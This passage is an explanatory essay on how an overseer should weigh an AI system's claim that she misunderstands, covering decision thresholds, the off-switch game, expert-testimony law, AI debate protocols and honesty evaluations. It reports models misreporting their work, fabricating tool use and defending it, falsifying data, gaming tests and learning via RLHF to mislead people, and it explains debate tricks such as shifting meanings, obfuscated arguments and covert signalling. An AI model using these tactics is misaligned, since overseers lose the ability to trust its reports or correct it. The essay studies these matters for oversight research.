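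In an earlier round of the same project, an overseer would have needed to stand by her doubts. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tested other models but set their limit on text too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A colleague who suspected a fault in the setup would have been right, however little she knew about the models being tested.

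Models tend to do better when the task is well defined. Hong and colleagues found that models were generally better at coding and data analysis than at work that calls for judgment. They removed a basic chart-making task from their tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The evaluation nonprofit METR found a similar divide in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

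A model's claims can deserve different weight within a single research project. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. So if a model tells a political scientist that she doesn't understand why its study needs a particular comparison group, she might start from a probability of 0.7 or higher that it is right, but she should start much lower if the claim is that she doesn't understand why the question is worth asking.

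How well a proposal reads is a poor guide to the starting probability. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared proposals by models with papers researchers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The models' proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in the experts' estimates of their chance of success. An overseer who can judge only the presentation will therefore tend to overrate the system.

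### How sure the overseer has to be

Even a well-founded probability that the system is right doesn't settle whether the overseer should accept its answer, because accepting a wrong answer can do far more harm than rejecting a right one. Suppose accepting a right answer gains 1 unit, accepting a wrong one loses 20, and rejecting the answer changes nothing. If the system is right with probability p, accepting gains p − 20(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is greater than 20/21, or about 95%.

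The second system in the table gets her to 90%, but at those stakes she would still lose about 1 unit on average each time she accepted, because the loss from one wrong answer in ten outweighs the gains from the other nine. To get from 70% to 95%, she would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8.6. From the 31% in the example about research proposals, she would need a ratio of about 45.

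A bare claim should change her decision only if it moves her confidence in the answer across the threshold for accepting it. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and she should accept at her initial 70%. A claim from any of the three systems in the table wouldn't change that, since even the third system's claim leaves her at 54%. If a wrong acceptance does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 75%, and a claim from the second system would justify accepting. If it does one and a half times as much harm, the threshold is 60%, and she should accept an answer that comes without a claim but reject it if the third system tells her that she doesn't understand.

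Rejecting can also do harm, so an overseer can't set her threshold by looking only at the worst that could happen if she accepts. Samuel Bowman's example was a system that proposes drugs for a new disease, where rejecting a good drug would lead to deaths. If rejecting a right answer loses 9 units and the other figures stay the same, accepting is the better choice whenever p is above two thirds. An overseer who puts p at 70% should then accept, even though accepting a wrong answer still loses 20.

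An overseer can often test an answer before deciding whether to accept it, and a claim too weak to justify accepting the answer may still justify testing it. At the original stakes, an overseer who is 70% confident that the system is right would reject its answer and gain nothing. A conclusive test would let her gain 1 unit 70% of the time, so it would be worth up to 0.7 units. The test is worth up to 0.9 units after a claim from the second system, but only about 0.54 after one from the third. She might reasonably respond to the second system's claim by commissioning a test she would otherwise have skipped, while still refusing to accept the answer on the claim alone.

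She may not know these numbers precisely, but she can work out from the stakes what ratio she needs. The ratio is how many times more often the system must make the claim when it is right than when it is wrong for the claim to justify accepting. If she needs a ratio of 45 and has never measured the system's behavior, even a rough estimate shows that the claim alone isn't enough.

### When the system discounts a veto

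The system can make the same sort of calculation about its overseer. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. Their robot is trying to do what is best for the person but isn't sure what that is. It can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or wait so that the person can stop it.

If the person stops all bad plans and only bad plans, the robot loses nothing by waiting for the person's decision. If the robot is unsure whether its plan is bad, it gains by waiting, because the person will stop the plan if it is. This uncertainty gives the robot a reason to leave the off switch alone, but the reason weakens if the person sometimes stops good plans or allows bad ones.

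Suppose a good plan gains 1 unit, a bad one loses 1 unit, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever kind of plan it is. A robot that thinks its plan is good with probability p expects 2p − 1 from carrying it out at once and p − e from waiting for the person to decide, so waiting is better only if e is less than 1 − p. A robot that is 70% sure would wait for a person who is wrong less than 30% of the time, but one that is 99% sure would wait only if the person is wrong less than 1% of the time.

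In this game, claiming that the overseer doesn't understand amounts to saying that e, her error rate, is high. A system that believes this and is very sure its plan is good has a reason to go ahead without asking, even though it wants only what is good for her. A larger possible loss gives it more reason to wait. If a bad plan loses 20 units instead of 1, a system that is 99% sure should wait unless the overseer is wrong more than about 17% of the time. She can make quite a few mistakes and still be worth consulting, because catching a rare disaster makes up for them.

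In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a series of orders from a person and treats each one as evidence of what the person wants, while allowing for mistakes. They showed that if people don't always order what is best for them, a robot that infers their preferences and acts on those can do better than one that simply obeys, because the obedient robot also carries out mistaken orders.

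This result depends on the robot having a good model of the person. Milli and colleagues also studied what happens when the model is flawed, such as when it leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a household robot wants to put a full fish tank on an antique cabinet, and its model of its owner includes her fondness for fish but not for the cabinet. The robot would then see her veto as a mistake. It might tell her that she doesn't understand how much weight the cabinet can hold, when she objected because water might stain it. Milli and colleagues suggest that robots might sometimes disobey, but should err on the side of obedience.

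Ryan Carey (2018) extends the objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructing cases in which a programming error in the robot's model of what people value removes its reason to obey a shutdown command. He argues that a system should obey such commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small part of it, which people have verified, works correctly. Whether it stopped would then not depend on its whole model of human values being right.

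The system gets both numbers in the calculation from the same model. If that model is missing something, the system may overestimate p, because it can't see what is wrong with the plan, and also e, because it can't see why anyone would object. It would then be most inclined to overrule its overseer exactly when she has noticed what it missed. The system can't rule this out by checking how confident it is. This is a reason to let a system argue against a veto but not act against one. A mistaken overseer will then sometimes stop a good plan, but her veto will still work as a check when the system's model is wrong.

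### The expert's say-so

Courts have long had to decide what to do with experts whose reasoning a judge or jury can't follow. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the United States Supreme Court considered the case of Robert Joiner, an electrician and former smoker with lung cancer who had worked with fluids contaminated by PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. His experts were prepared to testify that the PCBs had probably contributed to his cancer. Their evidence included studies in which infant mice injected with massive doses of PCBs developed a different kind of cancer from his. They also cited a study of workers at an Italian factory, although the researchers had been unwilling to say that PCBs caused the lung cancer deaths there.

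The Supreme Court held that the trial judge was entitled to exclude this testimony. Nothing requires a judge to admit an opinion "connected to existing data only by the *ipse dixit* of the expert", meaning the expert's word alone. The experts had data and credentials, but they had not shown how the data led to their conclusion, and the judge could decide that the gap between the two was too large.

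Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that calls an expert must show the judge that, more likely than not, the expert has enough facts or data, uses reliable methods, and applies them reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment made this standard of proof explicit. Experts may rely on experience, but under the rule's official notes, they should explain how that experience leads to their conclusion.

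Bayes' rule would give some weight to a well-qualified expert's unexplained opinion, but a judge can exclude it even though it may well be true. One reason is that jurors can't easily tell how much weight the opinion deserves and may give it too much. An overseer who has never measured how often a system's claims are right is in a similar position. For important decisions, she could likewise refuse to count the system's claim that she lacks understanding in favor of its answer until the system connects that claim to something she or someone else can examine. She would lose some right answers this way, as courts do.

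Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so a lawyer might try to avoid it by submitting a program's output without an expert to explain it. In August 2025 the federal judiciary's rules committee published a proposed Rule 707, which would hold such output to the same reliability standards as expert testimony, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. Public comment closed in February 2026. The proposal is not in force, and on the ordinary timetable for federal rules it could not take effect before December 2027.

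## How an argument can be made too vague or too large to refute

An overseer who won't accept a system's answer on trust will usually ask for its reasons, so a dishonest system needs an argument that withstands her questions. In their 2019 physics debates, Barnes and colleagues studied how experts defending wrong answers avoided being caught. Some changed the meaning of their words when challenged. Others made arguments so large that neither expert could find the mistake. In both cases, the critic can't say exactly what is wrong, and the debater can reply that the critic hasn't understood.

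### Words whose meaning shifts

At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, in statements of up to 350 characters. The team showed the transcripts to paid online workers, who tended to rush. It then switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. Even these judges didn't reliably find the right answer. The dishonest debater often ignored awkward questions, repeated the most persuasive part of their case, or claimed not to understand.

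In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice were denser in some places than in others. The dishonest debater didn't want to answer, so they pretended not to know what varying density meant and added a new question. An honest person might ask for the same clarification, so a judge can't treat one such reply as evidence of lying.

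The team tried a stricter format. Each debater supports a position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and the other debater objects to them. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the judge decides the whole debate on the narrow point left at the end. These rules make it harder to change the subject, but 250 characters leave little room to be precise.

In the iceberg puzzle, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "Its displacement" can mean the water pushed aside by the ice alone, or by the ice and the trapped air together. In the example with 90 grams of ice, some of the 90 cubic centimeters under water may be air at first, and once the air has gone, all 90 are ice. The ice alone then displaces more water than before, but the total displacement hasn't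 changed.

If the critic denies that the displacement increases, the debater can reply that they meant the displacement of the ice alone, which does increase. If the critic accepts this but denies that the water spills over, the debater can reply that they meant the displacement of everything under the surface, and that an increase in that would make the water spill. Each time, the debater can say that the critic misread them and point to the text for support, even though the argument works only if the phrase means both things at once.

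A judge can't simply penalize ambiguity, because honest debaters are ambiguous too. Barnes and colleagues noticed that even "weight" had two reasonable meanings in this puzzle, since the air around an iceberg holds it up very slightly. The honest debater could explain the switch, but the explanation took up scarce space and judges found it hard to follow.

### Asking a copy that doesn't know what has happened since

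The team's answer was cross-examination, which relies on the fact that people can copy an AI system. It works like this:

1. When a debater makes a statement, the organizers save a copy of the debater as it was at that moment.
2. Later, the opponent asks this copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since, or which claim the opponent wants to attack.
3. The opponent can put the same question to several fresh copies, which can't communicate with one another.
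4. The opponent then decides which claim to attack, and can show the judge any of the answers.

Suppose the opponent asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If the copies say it means only the ice, the opponent attacks the step from greater displacement to spilling water. If they say it includes the air, the opponent attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If the copies disagree, the opponent shows the judge both answers.

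A debater who is present can choose a meaning to suit the attack, but a copy doesn't know what the attack will be. The copies can't talk to one another, so to avoid a contradiction they must all settle on the same meaning, which commits the debater to it. If a copy refuses to answer or says that the question is badly framed, the opponent can rephrase it and, if the refusals continue, show them to the judge. The debater also can't easily rely on a claim later if its copies wouldn't say whether they accept it.

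Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but a dishonest debater says there are five, arguing that three are no larger than 5 and two more lie "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the debater has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, the only prime in that range is 7. Once a copy of the debater has said which meaning it intends, the opponent knows where to object.

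The same method could help an overseer who has only one adviser. If a system tells her that she misread its earlier statement, she can return the conversation to the point just after that statement and ask several fresh copies of the system what the statement meant. If they all give the meaning she objected to, she didn't misread it, but she still has to find out whether her objection is correct.

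A reader of the write-up pointed out that different answers don't always show dishonesty, because a debater could ask something so obscure and irrelevant that even honest teammates would answer it differently. Training debaters with this method may also be hard. A dishonest debater needs to be unpredictable to its opponent but predictable to its own copies, even though all of them are copies of one system. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates lose unless they make the same move, and suspected that the game has no stable solution.

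People can't be copied, so the team had to imitate cross-examination. If an answer surprised the opponent, the debaters went back to the original statement and continued from there with its meaning fixed. Another proposal was to bring in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the statement in question.

### What cross-examination adds in theory

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, for example as its square or cube. Irving and colleagues showed that a judge limited to polynomial time can get the right answer to any of these problems from two debaters who play perfectly.

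The debaters might disagree about the result of a computation with a billion steps. The dishonest debater gives a false result and says what was in the computer's memory halfway through. At least one half must now contain an error, and the honest debater says which. The dishonest debater then says what was in memory at the midpoint of that half, and so on. After about 30 halvings, a single step remains, and the judge can check it.

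The judge has to be able to read what the memory contained. If it is too large to write down, the debaters can describe it only loosely. As in the iceberg trick, the description of the halfway point can then mean one thing when the honest debater attacks the first half and another when the honest debater attacks the second. Debate without copies also cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer could search every possible debate using no more memory than one transcript takes up.

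With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask copies of the opponent about any bit of the memory. Their answers commit the opponent to one enormous description that nobody writes out, and the judge reads only the few bits that matter for the final step. Barnes and colleagues report a proof that this extends debate to NEXP, the class of problems where a correct "yes" has a proof that a computer can check, although the proof and the checking may be exponentially long. For a problem described in 100 symbols, that could mean something like 2<sup>100</sup> steps.

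All of this assumes that the honest debater can find an error anywhere in a computation of that size. Real debaters can't.

### One flaw in a thousand steps

Elizabeth Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, both jets must go equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue from the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, that one jet should go farther. She was fairly sure this second argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake. Cross-examination didn't help, because the words were clear enough and neither of the debaters she was playing knew where the error was.

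*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) named this the obfuscated argument problem and gave a recipe for producing it. A debater starts with the answer it has to defend and finds a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest expert would say and give the answer real support if the judge accepts it. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends each of these two statements in the same way, and keeps going.

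Their example from formal logic shows why this hides the error so well. Suppose F is false, and a debater arguing for F picks a statement A that nobody in the debate can settle. The debater claims that A is true, and that if A is true then F is true. Logicians count an "if ... then" statement as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first claim is false. Exactly one of the two is wrong, and a critic who can't settle A doesn't know which. The debater can split each claim again using another statement that nobody can settle. Each round doubles the number of claims but still leaves only one false, so after ten rounds there is one error among 1,024 claims.

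If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is flawed, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding the flaw, and would have to check 500 to have an even chance. An argument without flaws always passes the 20 checks, and the flawed one passes 98% of the time, so passing has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.02. An overseer who was 70% confident that the argument had no flaws should be 70.4% confident after it passes.

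Barnes and Christiano also use the number RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test can show that a number like this isn't prime without revealing its factors, and there is no publicly known way to find them efficiently on an ordinary computer. An honest debater who says the number has smaller factors can run the test and prove in a couple of steps that the test is reliable.

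The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 has no such factors. In a slightly tidied version of the example, this debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X, and none from X up to the square root of RSA-2048. Together these claims imply that the number is prime, because any composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but she can't always tell which. If she could, she could find a factor by halving the range about a thousand times. She can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about her proof.

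### "Trust the whole, you cannot follow it"

An overseer in this position hears one side say that the argument is sound but too complicated for her to follow. The other side says it contains a mistake but can't say where. Every step she checks is correct. She would hear and see the same things if the argument were sound and the critic were the dishonest one.

Someone can understand an argument and still be unable to find its flaw. The honest debater in the RSA-2048 example fully understands the false argument, but she can't locate the mistake because factoring is difficult. A system could present such a failure as incomprehension by saying that anyone who really understood the argument would either accept it or point to the faulty step. But an overseer who has good independent reasons to doubt a conclusion can keep doubting it even when she can't fault a single step, as Barnes did with the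 Bernoulli principle.

An honest debater can sometimes break the tie by arguing that the opponent would have found a mistake if there were one. Barnes and Christiano think this might work for RSA-2048, so they don't expect that example to defeat debate. Checking a short proof about a test is much easier than finding the factors of a huge number, so the opponent's failure to find a mistake in the proof is meaningful evidence in a way that the honest debater's failure to find a factor is not. But mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years, and in physics the debaters often couldn't explain to a layperson which errors an expert ought to be able to find. When a reader suggested debating whether an argument looked obfuscated, Barnes replied that an expert's only reasons may be that they have solved many problems and feel that one approach makes things messy.

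The judge also can't reject an argument just because it is long and depends on every step, because honest arguments can look like that too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of the honest arguments for two of their physics puzzles. With less than half of each expanded, they already had around 30 statements. To side with the honest debater on the final statements, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

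They argue that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something they couldn't prove to a layperson in a reasonable time, even with every step spelled out. Experts have concepts that shorten their reasoning, and they may trust those concepts because of long experience. To explain the conclusion without those concepts, an expert may need an argument so long and unfamiliar that she can't be sure of finding a mistake in it herself. A system that says "I can't show you this step by step" may therefore be honest and right.

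This greatly reduces what debate can guarantee. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have only polynomial time, a judge can trust only answers in a class called MA. Roughly, these are answers with a proof short enough to write out in full and check with some help from random choices. The two had hoped that debaters could justify an enormous argument by showing the judge small parts of it, but they came to believe that this works only if the argument is small or if it would take many mistakes to overturn it.

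Their evidence comes from a small number of people and puzzles. They thought they could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying, but they hadn't systematically asked other experts to find the flaws. Barnes wrote in 2025 that the recipe may not work for every kind of claim. She also thought the honest debaters might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

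### Writing out every step

This difficulty goes away if the debater has to write out the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) introduced a form of debate in which one system writes down every step in a form that a person could judge, and the other points to a step that it says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. The honest side needs about as much computation as solving the problem would take, even if the dishonest side has exponentially more, and the judge answers the same number of questions however long the argument is.

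*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from the same project, gives the example of a system that reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. It must leave out studies with clear flaws in their methods, so for each study it has to predict whether a person would see such a flaw. People couldn't feasibly check all these predictions during training. In the debate, the opponent disputes one of them, and a person looks at that study.

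A system may have learned shortcuts that replace a very large number of steps that a person could judge, and writing out all those steps may be impossible in practice. The debaters could save work by expanding only the parts they disagree about. But then the problem of obfuscated arguments returns, because the first system can list many subclaims that neither side can settle, and the opponent doesn't know which one to expand. The post suggests that the opponent could challenge the first system to solve similar problems for which the opponent has secretly planted a solution. This would test whether the system can settle such claims, but the test works only in some cases.

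Even when the opponent can catch every false step, the debater can still choose which true ones to present. People don't always judge a step the same way, so one version of doubly-efficient debate has the debater estimate how likely each outcome is and lets the opponent challenge an estimate that is clearly off. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show mathematically that a debater can shift its estimates by amounts too small to lose a challenge. Together these shifts can carry information about something the judge isn't deciding, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. So a system could win with the right answer and still give the judge an impression that the system chose. Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent also look for small shifts that persist over several rounds, which requires more work from the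 judge.

### Beating an argument without finding the flaw

Earlier protocols require the critic to pick out a false step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, ask only that the critic say how likely each step is to be true. Alice, the prover, defends an answer, and Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities:

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob says how likely it is to be right.
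2. Alice breaks her claim into a few subclaims that would together support it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. They then break this subclaim down in the same way.
5. When they reach a claim that is simple enough, a person judges whether it is true.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. She gets a small payment at the start if Bob agrees with her answer. In each round, she earns more if Bob's estimates for the subclaims don't fit his earlier estimate for the claim they support and she correctly named the direction of his error. If she named the wrong direction, she pays him. At the end, the payment depends on the gap between his last estimate and the person's judgment. The stakes grow every round, so Bob loses more if he is caught late than he could have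 gained earlier.

Suppose Alice's answer is false and she has hidden one flaw among 1,000 steps, but neither she nor Bob knows where it is. Her argument has ten parts, each of which divides into ten smaller parts, and each of those into ten steps. Bob is certain that her answer is wrong and that exactly one of the first ten parts is false, and he gives each a 10% chance of being the false one. Alice picks a part and divides it into ten, and Bob gives each of these a 1% chance of being false. When she divides one of these and picks a single step, he says that the step is 99.9% likely to be true.

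Bob's estimates are consistent at every layer, so Alice earns nothing from inconsistencies. She says that 99.9% is too low. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the step is true and she wins 0.001 units. In the remaining case the step is the flawed one and she loses 0.999. On average she gains nothing, so Bob has beaten her argument without knowing where the flaw was.

Now suppose Alice is honest and all 1,000 steps are true, but Bob gives the same estimates. She can show only that he was wrong by 0.1% about the last step, so she wins 0.001, the same payment the dishonest Alice gets 999 times out of 1,000. With the stakes multiplied by four each round, Bob would have paid her about 0.004 if he had truthfully agreed with her at the start, so he does better by denying a true claim.

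### Which honest arguments it rejects

To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the honest argument is stable, meaning that its conclusion doesn't depend too much on small doubts about its parts. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. If ρ is low, only serious mistakes would overturn the conclusion.

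| Argument | What would overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Three lines of evidence agree, and any two are enough | Mistakes in two of the three | 1.5 |
| Two thirds of 99 studies find that a drug works, and a majority is enough | Mistakes in 17 of the 66 favorable studies | About 4 |
| 50 of 99 studies find that it works | A mistake in any one of the 50 | 50 |
| A proof with 1,000 steps, all of them necessary | A mistake in any one step | 1,000 |

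The completeness half of the main theorem guarantees Alice a certain average payoff against any Bob if she can answer every subclaim correctly and has a stable argument. The soundness half guarantees that for any Alice, there is a Bob with somewhat more computing power who can hold her average payoff down almost in proportion to how often she answers correctly. Under these conditions, a prover trained to maximize its payoff should learn to answer nearly every question correctly. Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so an unstable argument doesn't help Alice defend a false answer.

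The protocol may reject a correct mathematical proof, or any long argument that fails if one step fails, when the prover has no more stable way to support the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handing mathematical claims to a proof-checking program and using debate for fuzzier evidence. They think people should in any case distrust an argument that depends very precisely on many uncertain judgments. The protocol also can't help a system that knows an answer from experience but can't break it into claims it can defend.

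Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) plain-language account, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the mathematics but said it doesn't solve her original examples. She thought the hard part had always been accepting honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, not rejecting everything that might be obfuscated. Her point still holds after a later correction to the theory, because an argument whose steps are all necessary becomes less stable with each added step.

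An honest system can sometimes avoid the problem by giving several separate arguments for its answer. It could support its answer about the floating ice with a calculation from the cube's weight, a physics teacher's explanation and a test in a kitchen glass. The judge could then doubt any one of these and still accept the conclusion, though she needs some reason to think they are independent.

The theorem has other limits. It concerns average results over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. Bob's computation also grows very fast with the number of subclaims in a layer, and ten subclaims multiply it by about a billion. In the discussion of the plain-language account, Geoffrey Irving explained that Alice and Bob must know roughly the same things. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may be able to make arguments that Bob can't defend against, so a weaker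 overseer can't simply take Bob's place.

The main theorem in the first version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error, and a version from July 2026 corrects it. Three months later, they and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice loses at once if Bob can show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, Bob picks one of her subclaims at random, with odds that depend on how the argument fits together, and they continue with that one. He doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

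If Alice's answer is wrong, each layer gives Bob at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false subclaim. With three layers and a ρ of 4, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching her, and about 300 debates have a 99% chance. If each claim rests on 99 studies, checking everything would mean looking at 970,299 claims. The guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

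Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol based only on people's verdicts can do much better unless it uses some information about how those verdicts relate to one another. Barnes and Christiano's pessimism about arguments that depend on every step was therefore justified for protocols that lack this information.

### Whether systems can learn to play this way

The proof for prover–estimator debate shows that a good Bob exists, but it constructs him from the true answers, which nobody has. Training would have to find him by trial and error. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried this with small language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long passages of text, with larger models as the final judge.

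The estimator didn't learn to give reliable probabilities. Its accuracy stayed around 60% in the smallest model, and its estimates stayed near 50% in a sample debate with a 3-billion-parameter model, even though it could read the passage. The prover hardly changed its behavior during training and often produced subclaims that had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training teaches, and say that scale alone doesn't explain the result. Their experiment can't establish this, because the models were too weak to break down a claim sensibly, the debates were shallow, and the judge's verdicts were noisy. They also didn't test any arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so they don't know whether the protocol would have caught one. They present the result as a problem for training, not a refutation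 of the theory.

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that a winning honest strategy may exist without the debaters being able to learn it from the judge's verdicts. They construct problems that two debaters can't learn to answer while competing, but can learn to answer after a limited number of mistakes if they cooperate.

Mistaken verdicts make learning harder still. In ordinary learning from examples, the damage from a few wrong labels is roughly proportional to their number. But Lechner and colleagues describe debate problems where every wrong verdict can cause many further mistakes. If the debaters would make ten mistakes with a perfect judge, five wrong verdicts can force about fifty. A dishonest debater produces such a verdict by convincing the judge that she has misunderstood, so that she drops a sound objection.

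## What happens when one system insists that its judge is wrong

Most people who use AI have only one system, with no opponent to expose its mistakes. If they object to its answer, it can admit a mistake, offer better reasons or insist that it was right.

### Standing by invented work

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have done things it couldn't do, such as running code on a laptop, and defended these claims when users questioned them. In one conversation, o3 gave a number that it said it had tested and found to be prime. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a copying error and still claimed to have run the test.

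That reply relies on an information gap, because the user can check the number but can't see the laptop, which doesn't exist. The system isn't claiming that the user fails to understand prime numbers, but its reply explains away a sound objection just as such a claim would. The user's best response is to ask what tools the system had, because a system that can't run code can't have run a test, however convincing its account sounds.

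Newer models do this less. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra compares it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks chosen to tempt a model into misreporting its work, for example by claiming checks it never made. With both models reasoning as long as they could, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't working, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often. The testers also left out the standard instructions that discourage such behavior, so these ratios show improvement between the models but don't measure how often users encounter the problem.

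Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. Astra falsified them in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when a human asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld a correction. In 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. For this reason, Apollo doesn't treat the low rates as substantial evidence about how Astra behaves elsewhere.

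### Rewarding a model for admitting it

Developers can also try to reward a model for admitting that it misbehaved. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model receives a prompt to write a confession, in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. Another model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it gained by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

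A model could still lie in the confession, and the model that scores the confession can make mistakes. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they still expect models to confess honestly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of writing something that merely fools the tests. Cheating then has the higher expected reward. In the confession, the model might again have a 50% chance of getting away with a lie. But it could also show how it fooled the tests, and if the scorer recognizes such an admission more than half the time, admitting it has a higher expected reward than lying. Checking one flaw that someone points out is much easier than confirming that an answer has none.

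One experiment used a scorer that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence whether or not it had 12 words, and the scorer missed more of these failures during training. The same scorer graded the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

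On average across OpenAI's tests, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time. This counts all answers, including those where it had nothing to confess, so it doesn't show how often a model that has misbehaved stays silent. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article about the experiment, gives a breakdown for five tests of whether the model made things up. It invented something and admitted it in 39.2% of answers, and invented something without admitting it in 2.9%. In 11% it confessed to an invention that hadn't happened, and in 42.2% it neither invented nor confessed anything. (These add up to 95.3%, and the article doesn't account for the rest.)

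The model confessed after about 93% of the answers that contained an invention and about 21% of those that did not. The likelihood ratio of a confession is therefore about 4.5, close to that of the second system in the earlier table. In these tests, 78% of the answers that came with a confession contained an invention, compared with 6% of the others. An overseer who asks for a confession in every dispute, and rejects the answer whenever she gets one, will catch most inventions but also reject some good answers.

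Confessions suit some disputes better than others. A model like o3 could confess that it never ran the test. But Barak and colleagues report that when confessions fail, the model is usually confused about what it did, and a system that sincerely but wrongly thinks its overseer has misunderstood has nothing to confess. They also warn that a model may honestly answer the questions people ask without revealing what nobody thought to ask about. An overseer could ask whether the system had any specific reason for saying she didn't understand. The published evaluations don't show how well that would work, because they covered instructions, jailbreaks, factual accuracy and an impossible coding task, but not arguments with a user.

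Training a model to confess changes the same weights that produce its answers, so it might also change the answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting an honest "personality" into a small set of extra weights that stay off while the model does its ordinary work. The paper also describes work by Li and colleagues, who trained models to admit mistakes on simple factual questions and found that the models became more willing to admit to hidden objectives. That suggests honesty about small things may carry over to larger ones, though admitting to an objective is different from conceding an argument.

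### How approval teaches a model to convince

Training on human approval can teach a model to defend wrong answers even if nobody intends it to. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this with two small models of about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers trained both further with rewards that imitated human approval. The programming model was rewarded for passing each problem's two simplest tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests of their own.

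After the models' extra training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. The training had barely made the models more accurate, but people approved of their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often.

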